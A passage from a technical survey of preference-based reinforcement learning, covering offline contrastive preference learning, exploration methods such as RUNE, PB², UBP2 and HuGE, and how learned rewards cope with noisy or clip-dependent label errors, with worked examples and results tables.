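Suppose the best recorded action in some state has a value of 0.8, and a value-based agent's network estimates 1.2 for an action that doesn't appear in the recordings. An agent that can still act in the environment would try the action, find it worse than expected, and correct the estimate. An agent that learns only from recordings can't try it, so the error remains and can spread to the estimates for earlier states. Sparse rewards make this worse because few recorded moves lead to a reward that could keep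 the estimates accurate.

Qiu and colleagues avoid estimating values by using *contrastive preference learning*. This builds on the idea that people judge clips by the optimal advantage of the actions in them. If the best policy is one that balances reward against staying random, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under that policy. We can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the preference formula in place of a learned reward. Leaving out discounting, the probability that a successful segment beats a failed one becomes

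$$P(+ \succ -) = \frac{e^{\alpha L_+}}{e^{\alpha L_+} + e^{\alpha L_-}},$$

where L₊ and L₋ are the sums of the log-probabilities of the actions in the two segments, and α is a constant.

For example, suppose each segment has two moves and α is 1. If the policy gives each successful move a probability of 0.5 and each failed move a probability of 0.1, the formula gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. Training raises this number by making the successful moves more likely relative to the failed ones. The method never has to estimate how much reward will follow an action.

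Comparing successes with recorded failures doesn't settle how to treat actions missing from the recordings. Qiu and colleagues therefore also generate synthetic behaviour outside the range of the data and label it worse than the successes, which discourages the policy from choosing actions the data don't cover. They report that the method learned more efficiently and performed substantially better than existing methods on several sparse-reward benchmarks.

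The method addresses a different difficulty from the one in Montezuma's Revenge, because it needs examples of success before training begins. Like SORS, it learns about the goal from past successes. But SORS can use what it has learned to collect new attempts and test them against the sparse reward, while a policy trained on a fixed dataset gets no further evidence. The synthetic failures don't provide any, because their labels are based on the assumption that unfamiliar behaviour is worse. In a task with many routes to the goal, some of that behaviour might have worked, and the agent can't find out.

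## How does an agent find behaviour worth comparing?

An agent that can still act in its environment can try things that no recording contains. But if it learns from preferences, it faces the circular problem that stopped agents in Montezuma's Revenge. The reward model learns only from clips of what the agent has done, and the agent improves only as the reward model does. An agent that has made some progress can also get stuck this way, because if its clips all look alike, comparing them barely improves the reward model, and the next clips look like the last ones.

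*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) gives an example from a two-dimensional navigation task. After four labels, the learned reward favoured the upper-left part of the map. An agent that only followed this reward kept going there, so its later labels mostly compared trips to that same area. After 20 labels it was still stuck there, although a better area lay elsewhere.

One approach is to send the agent to states where the reward model is uncertain, so that new labels provide more information. Another is to ask people which states look promising and use their answers to guide exploration, but not as the reward.

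### Varied clips before the first label

In the 2017 Atari experiments, the first 500 comparisons showed random play. PEBBLE (2021), a method that much later work builds on, replaces random play with a period of exploration without labels. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, describes this period as a loop in which the agent acts, receives an exploration bonus for each state it reaches, stores the move, and trains on the bonus.

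The bonus is the distance between the new state and one of its nearest neighbours among the states already visited. A robot arm that moves to a position 0.3 units from anything it has tried earns a bonus 30 times as large as it would for a position 0.01 units away. The agent therefore spreads out over the states it can reach, so the first clips show a range of behaviour. It then trains with SAC on a reward learned from comparisons. Like the 2018 Atari agents, it updates the rewards of stored moves as the reward model changes.

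This gives the reward model a better start, but the bonus treats all unfamiliar positions alike. It also stops when labelling begins, just when the agent could start using information from the labels.

### Exploring where the reward models disagree

RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added to PEBBLE, keeps exploring after labelling begins. It trains three reward models on the same labels, each starting from different random weights and learning from different random batches. The agent's reward is

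$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where the first term is the average of the three predictions and the second is their standard deviation multiplied by a weight β. The weight starts at β₀ = 0.05 and shrinks at a rate ρ (rho), so the agent explores less as training goes on.

For example, suppose the three models predict rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for one action. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.008, so the total reward is 0.510. For another action, they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is slightly lower, at 0.50, but the standard deviation is 0.327, which raises the total to 0.516. The agent therefore favours the second action at the start of training. If ρ is 0.0001, the weight on the standard deviation halves about every 6,900 steps. After 20,000 steps, the second action's total reward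 has fallen to 0.502, and the agent favours the first.

Each prediction lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus for one step can't exceed about 0.05. A bonus this small mainly affects choices between actions with similar predicted rewards.

Earlier methods used disagreement between reward models to choose which clips to label. RUNE also uses it to guide the agent's exploration, so that the clips available for labelling include behaviour the models disagree about.

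Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A program labelled pairs of 50-step segments by comparing their total true rewards. The table shows final success rates with the smaller of the two label budgets tried for each task. All figures are averages of five runs, with standard deviations. The last row uses a PPO agent instead of PEBBLE.

| Task | Labels | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
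|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press (PPO) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

On the six PEBBLE tasks, RUNE raised the average success rate from about 82% to 95%. It did better on every task, but several of the differences could come from a single run. For example, four runs that always succeeded and one that always failed would give a result of 0.80 ± 0.40. If that happened on Door Close, RUNE's whole advantage there would come from one failed baseline run.

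Liang and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with three ordinary exploration bonuses, which rewarded unusual states, errors in predicting the next state, and disagreement between several such predictions. All three made learning faster, and RUNE made it faster still. This suggests that exploration in general helps with learning from preferences, and that uncertainty about the reward is a useful guide to where to explore. In the tasks where they checked, RUNE's reward models also ended up closer to the true reward, as measured by EPIC distance.

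### Covering the behaviour the agent will try next

Labels that reduce a reward model's uncertainty don't always help the agent much. For example, the model may be uncertain about a robot arm waving behind its own base, but the agent may have no reason to move there. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore introduces QPA, which draws pairs for labelling from the current policy's recent behaviour. These labels are relevant to what the agent is doing now, but they may provide no information about better behaviour that it hasn't tried.

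In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that reward models score behaviour reliably when it resembles their training clips, but poorly when it is unfamiliar. The errors do most harm on behaviour close to the current policy, because the next update can take the agent straight there. The endless Pong rallies in 2017 fit this description.

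Zhu and colleagues' method, proximal policy exploration, has two parts. One pushes the agent towards behaviour that is near its current policy but has few labels. The other chooses a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips for comparison, so that the reward model learns about new behaviour without becoming less accurate on behaviour it already covers. They report that, on continuous control tasks, the method used both labels and experience more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

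*SENIOR* (2025) also takes into account what people have liked so far. It divides how often a state appears in the preference data by how often it appears in a sample of the agent's experience, and gives a larger bonus when this ratio is higher. For example, a region that makes up 20% of the preference data and 2% of the agent's visits has a ratio of 10. A region that makes up 5% of each has a ratio of 1, so the agent gets a much smaller bonus there. This bonus directs exploration more narrowly than a novelty bonus, but it gives the agent little encouragement to visit a promising state that has never appeared in the preference data. As in RUNE, the weight of the bonus decays during training.

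### When several reward models agree too soon

RUNE works only if the reward models disagree where their predictions are unreliable. If they all make the same error, the agent gets no bonus for exploring behaviour that could correct it. Driss and colleagues argue that the models often don't disagree where they should. In their navigation example, several networks trained on the same labels produced very similar reward functions, and agents that each followed a different network took heavily overlapping paths.

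PB² instead trains several agents, three in the main experiments, and rewards them for behaving differently from one another. One agent, called the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The others maximise

$$r_\phi(s,a) + \lambda \ln q(i \mid s),$$

where r<sub>φ</sub> is the learned reward and q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network, seeing only the state s, gives to agent i having visited it. If all three agents visit a state equally often, the network can only guess, and the second part of the reward is λ × ln(1/3). With λ = 0.5, this is −0.55. In a state that only agent i visits, it is close to zero. Each agent therefore gains by going where the others don't.

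An agent gets this extra term only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's. The term also switches off for a while after each update of the reward model, so that the agents can adjust to the new reward before spreading out again. People then compare clips from different agents, which tend to be easier to tell apart.

In the navigation example, PB² found a path to the better region within 20 labels. Driss and colleagues also tested it on two navigation tasks with very few labels. The table shows average returns over five runs (higher is better) at the smallest and largest label budgets for each task, which differ between the two.

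| Method | 2D Navigation, 4 labels | 2D Navigation, 10 labels | PointMaze, 8 labels | PointMaze, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211.3 | −126.5 | 18.9 | 146.1 |
| QPA | −405.7 | −112.1 | 30.7 | 110.6 |
| PEBBLE | −323.6 | −164.5 | 33.2 | 98.1 |
| RUNE | −359.8 | −147.1 | 36.3 | 90.2 |

PB² did best for most of the label counts tried, but not with 10 labels in 2D Navigation or 8 in PointMaze. According to the paper, the 90% rule guarantees that PB² does at least as well as a single agent. But that rule applies to the learned reward, which can be badly wrong after eight labels. The results also varied widely between runs.

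RUNE did worse than PEBBLE at six of the eight budgets in these two tasks, although it had improved on PEBBLE throughout the Meta-World tests. This may be because a handful of labels is too few to make disagreement between networks informative. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so they are a reason for caution about RUNE but not evidence that it does harm.

PB² has a clearer advantage when similar clips get unreliable labels. On a simulated walking task, the program chose between two clips at random whenever their returns were within 10% of each other. PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With perfect labels, PB² and QPA did about equally well on the walking and running tasks. A version with several agents but no reward for behaving differently performed much like QPA, so the gain seems to come from that reward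 rather than the number of agents.

### Planning visits to uncertain places

RUNE's agent has to learn from experience that an uncertain place is worth visiting. UBP2, introduced by Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, learns to predict what its actions will do, so it can imagine several sequences of actions and choose one before moving. It scores each sequence of H steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right).$$

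Each μ (mu) is an average prediction, and each σ (sigma) measures uncertainty. The letter r stands for reward, d for dynamics (what happens after an action), and q for the value of continuing after the last imagined step. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Once the label budget runs out, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

UBP2 also chooses which clips to compare. It considers pairs from all of the agent's stored behaviour and ranks highest those whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain.

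Nabail and colleagues tested it on ten Meta-World tasks, with 5 to 15 runs per task. They measured the success rate averaged over a million training steps, so an agent that fails for the first half and then always succeeds scores 50. The table shows what happened when they removed one part at a time.

| Version | Average success over training (%) |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1 |
| Without uncertainty about the reward | 75.5 |
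| Without uncertainty about the value | 74.3 |
| Without uncertainty about the dynamics | 69.8 |
| Without its choice of clips | 69.3 |
| Planning with none of these | 62.6 |
| RUNE | 60.8 |

UBP2 beat RUNE by about 15 percentage points on average. On the hardest task, which involves a hammer, UBP2 scored 29.9 and RUNE scored 4.6. RUNE did slightly better at pressing a coffee button, and the two performed almost equally at sweeping an object into a hole.

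Removing the uncertainty about the reward made almost no difference, even though RUNE depends on it. Removing uncertainty about the dynamics mattered more. Reward uncertainty may still help on its own, since a version that used only that and the choice of clips scored 67.7. But it seems largely redundant when the agent also seeks out places where it can't predict what its actions will do. The agent may need to learn how to move the hammer before a label about hammering helps much.

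### Sparse tasks and hidden dense rewards

None of these robot experiments shows that preferences overcome a sparse reward. In the tests of RUNE, UBP2 and PB², a program made the labels using the true reward, which the agent couldn't see. Meta-World's true reward gives credit for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to a handle. If two clips both fail, the program can still rank the one that came closer higher. PB²'s navigation tests had few labels, which Driss and colleagues distinguish from having sparse rewards.

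In the corridor with 20 junctions, this would mean that the judge knows the route and can tell which of two attempts made more progress. The experiments therefore show that exploration can reduce the number of labels an agent needs when the labels already indicate progress, but not that exploration can find a reward when every label is a tie.

If a program compared clips only by whether the agent had succeeded, RUNE's reward models would at first learn that all familiar behaviour is equally good. They might still disagree about junctions the agent had rarely reached, because they started from different random weights. The bonus would work much like an ordinary novelty bonus, but it would fade too soon. Random play takes about two million moves to reach the end of the corridor. By then, even the slowest decay that Liang and colleagues tried would have reduced the bonus's weight to about two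 billionths of its original value.

UBP2's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case either. Nabail and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. One condition is that the true reward changes continuously from state to state, so a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at the goal breaks it. The proof also assumes well-calibrated statistical models, while the experiments use neural networks.

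### Using comparisons only as directions

All these methods still train the agent on the learned reward, so a mistake in that reward can change what the agent tries to achieve. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, point out that a reward normally both defines success and guides the agent towards it. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), uses comparisons only to guide the agent.

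HuGE applies to tasks where the goal is a particular state, such as an open microwave or a finished stack of blocks.

1. A person sees two states that the agent has reached and picks the one closer to the goal.
2. A network called the goal selector learns from these answers to estimate how far each state is from the goal.
3. The program picks a state the agent has already visited, usually one that the goal selector rates as close to the goal.
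4. The agent uses its policy to return to that state, then takes random actions from there.
5. The policy trains on the agent's own attempts, with no reward from the goal selector.

Step 5 works because every attempt demonstrates how to reach the states the agent visited. In the corridor, an attempt that reaches junction 11 and then fails earns no reward, but it is still a correct demonstration of how to reach junction 11. The policy takes the current state and a goal as input. During training, the program picks a state the agent reached later in the same attempt, treats it as the goal, and makes the actions that led there more probable. This is called *hindsight relabelling*.

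Steps 3 and 4 resemble Go-Explore, but HuGE returns to a state it has visited by acting instead of restoring a saved game, so it can run on a physical robot. It also uses people's answers to avoid exploring in every direction.

The program picks state g with probability proportional to e<sup>−αd(g)</sup>, where d(g) is the estimated distance to the goal and α controls how strongly the program favours states that seem closer. With α = 1, it picks states at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4 about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. With α = 5, it picks the first more than 99% of the time. With α = 0, it ignores the comparisons and picks all three equally often.

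These estimates are never used as a reward, so the agent has no reason to wait at junction 20 of the corridor, where it waited when each state's value was its reward. If a goal selector rates junction 20 highly, the agent goes there and then acts at random, and its first random move has a 50% chance of taking it to the end. People's labels created reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge, but HuGE lets people point towards promising places without rewarding the agent for staying in them.

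### The same information as a guide or as a reward

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE in six simulated tasks. In two, the agent has to find its way through rooms or a maze. In the other four, a robot arm pushes an object around walls, opens three parts of a kitchen in order, stacks three blocks, or builds a small castle-like structure. In the main comparison, a program made the labels using a hand-written formula for distance from the goal.

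The table shows each method's final distance from the goal, averaged over four runs. Lower is better, and each task has its own units.

| Task | HuGE | Hindsight relabelling without guidance | PPO, reward learned from preferences | PPO, distance formula as reward | PPO, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
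| Pushing around walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 7.63 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Building the castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.75 |

Unlike the Meta-World experiments, these experiments include agents trained on a truly sparse reward, and those agents made little or no progress. But HuGE's labels were not sparse. For the kitchen and the two building tasks, the distance formula even specified the right order of steps. HuGE's progress therefore didn't come from the sparse reward alone.

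When PPO received the distance formula directly as its reward, it solved the maze but made almost no progress with the blocks. HuGE succeeded at both using only comparisons based on the same formula. Torne and colleagues hadn't adjusted the formula to suit either method. A rough measure of progress can apparently be good enough for choosing where to explore but too crude to use as a reward.

Unlike PPO, though, HuGE also returns to earlier states and trains by hindsight relabelling. The second column of results shows that hindsight relabelling alone wasn't enough. But the experiments don't include an agent that returns and relabels like HuGE while also training on the learned reward, so we can't say how much of the gain comes from keeping the preferences out of the reward.

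We also know little about how much the comparisons add to returning and exploring. The experimenters tested undirected exploration from rarely visited states only in the four rooms, where it ended at a distance of 0.13 on average and took longer than HuGE. The agent would hardly need comparisons in the corridor, because wrong turns lead nowhere and it could return to the furthest junction it had reached. Comparisons should matter more in a building with many side rooms, where undirected exploration would search every side room.

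Learning a goal selector also reduced the number of labels needed. In an earlier method, the agent explored from states that a person had picked, without learning a general rule from those choices. HuGE needed 40% to 59% fewer labels than this method in the four rooms, depending on how often the person gave feedback. The agent eventually reached the goal even when the goal selector stopped learning while the agent was still in the second room.

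### Labels from a crowd and tests on a real robot

People then supplied the labels for the kitchen task. The researchers recruited 109 volunteers in 13 countries through their collaborators' acquaintances. Each volunteer saw a video of the task and could answer about 30 comparisons at any time of day, taking less than two minutes on average. Together they gave 2,678 labels in about three hours of work.

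The agent learned faster from these labels than from the distance formula. It also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people, though this may be because it had more labels. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contained information that the formula left out. The same may have been true of human labels in Enduro. Volunteers could skip a pair if they were unsure, and training continued even when nobody was answering.

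HuGE also learned two tasks directly on a physical robot, from camera images. Picking up objects and putting them in place took about 130 labels and either 20 or about 30 hours of training, as the paper gives both figures. Drawing the letter U took 150 labels and about six hours. Nobody had written a reward for drawing, so two people scored the results from 0 to 10.

These budgets are much smaller than the thousands of labels in the Meta-World experiments, but the robot's policy and goal selector first trained on five imperfect demonstrations of each task. The demonstrations also supplied comparisons, since the program assumed that later states in a demonstration were closer to the goal. The tests show that the method can work on real hardware within a practical time, but they don't show how much people's labels helped and how much the demonstrations did.

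### When bad directions become more than a delay

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong labels only slow HuGE down, because the policy still learns correct ways to reach the places it visits. In one four-rooms test, they added large errors to the distances used to produce the labels. The goal selector then favoured three places, only one of which was the goal. The agent learned to reach all three and could go to the right one when asked. An agent that used the same estimates as a reward might have settled at one of the two wrong places.

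The length of the delay depends on the error and on α. Suppose biased labels make a dead end seem 3 units closer to the goal than the start of the correct route. With α = 1, the agent goes to the dead end about 20 times as often, so roughly one trip in 21 takes it towards the correct route. With α = 5, it goes to the dead end more than 3 million times as often. The labels still haven't changed what counts as success, but in practice the agent may never reach the goal.

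The policy can also learn poor behaviour from its own attempts. If the agent wanders around a room before reaching the door, hindsight relabelling treats the whole detour as a way to reach the door. Keeping preferences out of the reward prevents a biased judge from redefining the task, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finds the shortest route.

HuGE also needs someone to specify the goal as a state. This is easy for a stack of blocks but harder for a task such as walking gracefully, where success depends on the whole movement. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) introduces LOPE, which uses preferences between whole trajectories instead. LOPE steers the agent towards preferred trajectories and learns the policy from the preferences without fitting a reward model.

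LOPE draws on *state marginal matching*, which trains a policy to visit states in chosen proportions. The agent explores everywhere if the proportions are equal, and learns to imitate an expert if they come from the expert's demonstrations. Preferred trajectories can guide the agent's exploration without expert demonstrations, because they come from the agent's own attempts.

LOPE avoids the errors of a separate reward model and gives the agent no reward at each step. Its preferences shape the policy itself, whereas HuGE keeps preferences out of the objective. An annotator who favours the wrong kind of trajectory could therefore affect what LOPE's agent learns to do as well as where it explores. The annotator gives preferences only early in training, so this feedback can't correct problems that first appear later.

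## Are rewards learned from preferences robust to noise?

Noise can affect a learned reward in several ways. The reward signal behind the labels may be noisy, in which case learning from comparisons might filter the noise out. The labels themselves may be wrong. The reward model may also fit its labels well but fail when conditions change, for example when a new agent starts learning from it. Robustness to each problem needs to be assessed separately because a method can handle one and fail on another.

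### Comparing clips of a noisy reward

Suppose a program labels clips by adding up a reward signal that has a random error at every step. The errors are independent, average zero, and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). Variances add, so the error in the total for a clip of k steps has a standard deviation of σ√k, and the error in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of σ√(2k). If the better clip is truly ahead by Δ (delta), noise reverses the comparison with probability

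$$P(\text{reversed}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2k}}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

When two 25-step clips differ by one point, the program picks the wrong one about 8% of the time if σ = 0.1. If σ = 0.5, it is wrong about 39% of the time, which is not much better than guessing at random.

Longer clips help if one clip is better at every step, because the true difference Δ then grows in proportion to the clip length k, while the noise grows only with √k. But if the whole difference comes from a single reward, as it usually does when rewards are sparse, extra steps only add noise. With σ = 0.1, going from 25 to 100 steps then raises the error rate from 8% to 24%. Most pairs of clips in sparse-reward tasks also have no true difference, so noise makes the preference random where an exact reward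 would give a tie.

The reward model can still learn from noisy labels because it fits all of them together. If the errors are unrelated to what the clips show, they average out over enough labels. Even at a 39% error rate, the majority of 100 labels for the same kind of pair is right about 99% of the time. Noise shrinks the fitted difference between the two clips' predicted reward sums without changing its sign. The difference is about 2.5 at an 8% error rate and about 0.45 at 39%.

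Noise can even preserve information about the size of a difference. With σ = 0.5, noise reverses a three-point difference about 20% of the time, so the fitted difference is 1.4, roughly three times the 0.45 for a one-point difference. Without noise, both pairs produce the same label every time, so the labels don't show which difference was larger. But measuring how often noise reverses each kind of pair takes many labels, and with only a few, the sizes are lost, as they were in Seaquest.

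This averaging does not require comparisons. A network that predicts the noisy reward directly would average out the same errors, as an ordinary critic does. It would also have a number to learn from at every step, whereas a comparison reduces 50 steps to one label. Comparisons have an advantage when a few errors are enormous. A single erroneous reward of 1,000 can dominate a squared-error fit, but it can change only the labels of pairs that include that step.

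Comparisons also cancel an error that has the same average everywhere, because it changes both totals equally. But the learned reward's zero point is still arbitrary, so an agent may still avoid the goal.

Other systematic errors remain. Suppose a faulty signal in the corridor rewards one in ten wrong turns at the first junction. If we compare a clip of that wrong turn with a clip that earns nothing, the wrong turn wins one time in ten and ties otherwise. The best fit predicts a reward about 0.2 higher for the wrong turn, however many labels there are. A person watching the clips could avoid the error by ignoring the signal, but their preferences would then replace the noisy reward rather than filter it.

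### Few direct tests

A direct test would train one agent on the noisy reward and another on a reward learned from comparisons based on that noisy reward. It should also include a third agent whose reward model predicts the noisy reward directly, to separate the effect of using comparisons from the effect of fitting a network. Published tests of this kind are hard to find.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study. It adds noise to the underlying reward, then converts the noisy reward into ratings, comparisons and other kinds of feedback. As the formula predicts, the noise mostly flips comparisons between segments with similar rewards. The reward models' validation loss fell steadily even with noise, but this doesn't show that an agent would do better with the learned reward than with the noisy one.

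*ResponseRank* (2025) adds noise in the same way to test a reward model that also learns the strength of each preference from simulated response times, which is one way to recover the magnitudes that comparisons discard. This model generally did better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when there was little noise, and did worse only at noise levels where agents did badly with either model. On a simulated running robot and a driving task, it stayed stable as noise increased. But the study compares two ways of learning from preferences, and neither study appears to include an agent trained directly on the noisy reward. Whether comparisons filter noise better than ordinary training therefore remains largely untested, even though good methods exist for correcting noisy rewards directly.

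### Why some wrong labels matter more than others

Human judges make mistakes even when the reward is clear. Contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs in the Atari experiments, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites estimates from 5% to 38%.

The damage from a mistake depends on how different the clips are. Suppose the reward model predicts sums that differ by d. A label that contradicts this prediction pushes the model e<sup>d</sup> times as hard as a label that agrees with it. If d is 0.1, the wrong label pushes only 1.1 times as hard, so an occasional mistake is easily outweighed. If d is 5, it pushes about 148 times as hard. (The assumption that a judge answers at random 10% of the time limits this effect.)

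Another, simpler reason is that confusing two similar states often does little harm. If a judge confuses a pole leaning by 2 degrees with one leaning by 3, the learned reward may rank them in the wrong order, but this hardly affects how an agent should balance the pole. As long as the judge can tell 2 degrees from 20, the reward still falls as the pole tips over.

This reasoning assumes that clips that look alike earn similar rewards, which is often false when rewards are sparse. A clip that ends just before the agent takes a key looks almost the same as one that ends just after, but a judge who confuses them misses the only rewarded event.

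### Errors that depend on the clips

Most tests of wrong labels flip each label with the same probability. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead made the probability depend on the clips. They tested several patterns:

- *Distance* noise affects pairs of clips with similar recorded states and actions. A variant measures similarity using a neural network's compressed description of each clip.
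- *Magnitude* noise affects pairs in which one robot applies much more torque to its joints than the other, on the theory that jerky movement is hard to judge.
- *Margin* noise affects pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal rewards.
- *Hybrid* noise combines margin noise with one of the other patterns.

The agents learned with *RIME* (2024), a method designed to handle wrong labels. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the reward model's predictions and flips some of those that strongly disagree. The table shows average final returns over five runs on three simulated robots, with 10% or 40% of labels wrong.

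| Pattern of errors | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Distance | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Distance, compressed | 884 | 94 | 601 | 212 | 402 | 130 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
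| Distance and margin | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |
| Magnitude and margin | 728 | 90 | 522 | 79 | 478 | 58 |

At an error rate of 10%, errors that depended on the clips gave lower returns than uniform errors in 20 of 24 comparisons, counting two patterns not in the table, though many of the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. Still, a method that handles uniform errors may fail with other kinds. On HalfCheetah, raising the rate of uniform errors from 10% to 40% roughly halved the return, while margin errors at 40% stopped the agent from learning.

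Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar clips are easier to handle because a wrong preference between them does the reward model little harm. The results support this on Walker at 40% noise, where the agent scored 360 with distance noise and 120 with uniform noise, but on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, distance noise was usually slightly worse than uniform noise. This may be partly because RIME looks for labels that strongly contradict its predictions. An error on two similar clips contradicts them only weakly, so it does less harm but is more likely to stay in the data.

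Margin noise can be worse because it depends on which clips have similar predicted rewards, not on which clips are actually similar. Early in training, the reward model may predict nearly equal rewards for an agent that walks and one that falls over. Flipping that label hides one of the most important differences for the model to learn. As the model improves, the errors shift to the pairs it still can't distinguish.

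Removing wrong labels isn't always worthwhile, either. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, none of which is designed to detect wrong labels. RIME still did not come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, often did worst, perhaps because those labels repeated the model's mistakes. RUNE tended to be the most stable, although the experiment doesn't show whether its exploration bonus was the reason.

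### A judge that was wrong 46% of the time

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as judges to compare images from two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm. The table compares returns under the models' labels with returns under labels that have uniform errors at the same rate. Higher returns are better. All CartPole returns are negative, so the best are closest to zero.

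| Task | Size of judge (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the judge's labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

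The agent learned to balance the pole in CartPole even though the smallest judge mislabelled nearly half of the pairs. It failed completely when errors at the same rate were spread uniformly across the pairs. Most of the judge's mistakes were on pairs of similar images.

A judge can be wrong this often and still be useful. Suppose, for example, that 90% of pairs are nearly identical and the judge guesses on all of them, while the other 10% differ clearly and the judge gets 92% of those right. Its total error rate is 45.8%. If it made errors at that rate uniformly across all pairs, it would label only about 54% of the clear pairs correctly. The overall error rate is therefore of little use unless we also know which pairs the judge gets wrong.

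The pattern didn't hold for the larger CartPole judges, whose labels gave worse returns than labels with uniform errors at the same rate. The larger models ran only once, so this could be chance. The agent didn't learn to solve the football task from any judge's labels. The task requires judging depth, and the goal sometimes hides most of the ball, so two images can look alike even though they differ in the way that matters.

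### Rewarding similarity to preferred clips

The usual loss treats each comparison as a separate fact to fit. Rajaram and colleagues developed SARA (Similarity as Reward Alignment) to rely less on any single label. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected clips, and forgets which clip beat which.
2. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, then combines groups of clips into one list per group.
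3. Training makes groups of preferred clips resemble each other and differ from groups of rejected clips. The program reshuffles the groups on every pass through the data.
4. The agent's reward is the similarity between its recent behaviour and the combined description of all the preferred clips.

A few bad clips placed in the preferred set by mistake should have little effect on the combined description, because they have little in common with the other clips. Rajaram and colleagues got lower returns in most of the settings they tested when they replaced groups with individual clips and fitted an ordinary reward model.

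The main tests used human labels for recorded robot behaviour, with 100 to 500 pairs per dataset. The experimenters flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that expressed a preference. On one set of recordings from a hopping robot, raising the error rate from 0% to 20% reduced the return from 74.5 to 49.8 with an ordinary reward model, but only from 84.7 to 82.9 with SARA. Across six datasets and four error rates, SARA beat this reward model in 16 of 24 settings, and its return was 5.5 points higher on average over all 24.

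Rajaram and colleagues report that this advantage is statistically significant, but their test treats the 24 settings as independent, although they come from only six datasets. SARA also isn't best when labels are good. On another set of hopping recordings with no flipped labels, it scored 80.5, while a method that learns a policy directly from preferences scored 108.1. With 20% of labels flipped, that method fell to 28.9 and SARA scored 85.2.

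Agents can get high returns in these tests even when the learned reward is inaccurate. On walking recordings that included expert behaviour, the ordinary reward model with 40% errors had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, yet the agent still scored 93.7, compared with 107.6 for an agent trained on the true reward. An agent can apparently do well with a poor reward when the recordings already contain good behaviour, but an agent that has to explore doesn't have such recordings to learn from.

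SARA's reward might discourage exploration. If an agent discovers a better strategy that looks unlike any in the preferred set, that strategy could score low on similarity and so earn a low reward. New labels might correct this, but Rajaram and colleagues leave learning from labels that keep arriving to future work.

### Irrelevant information in the input

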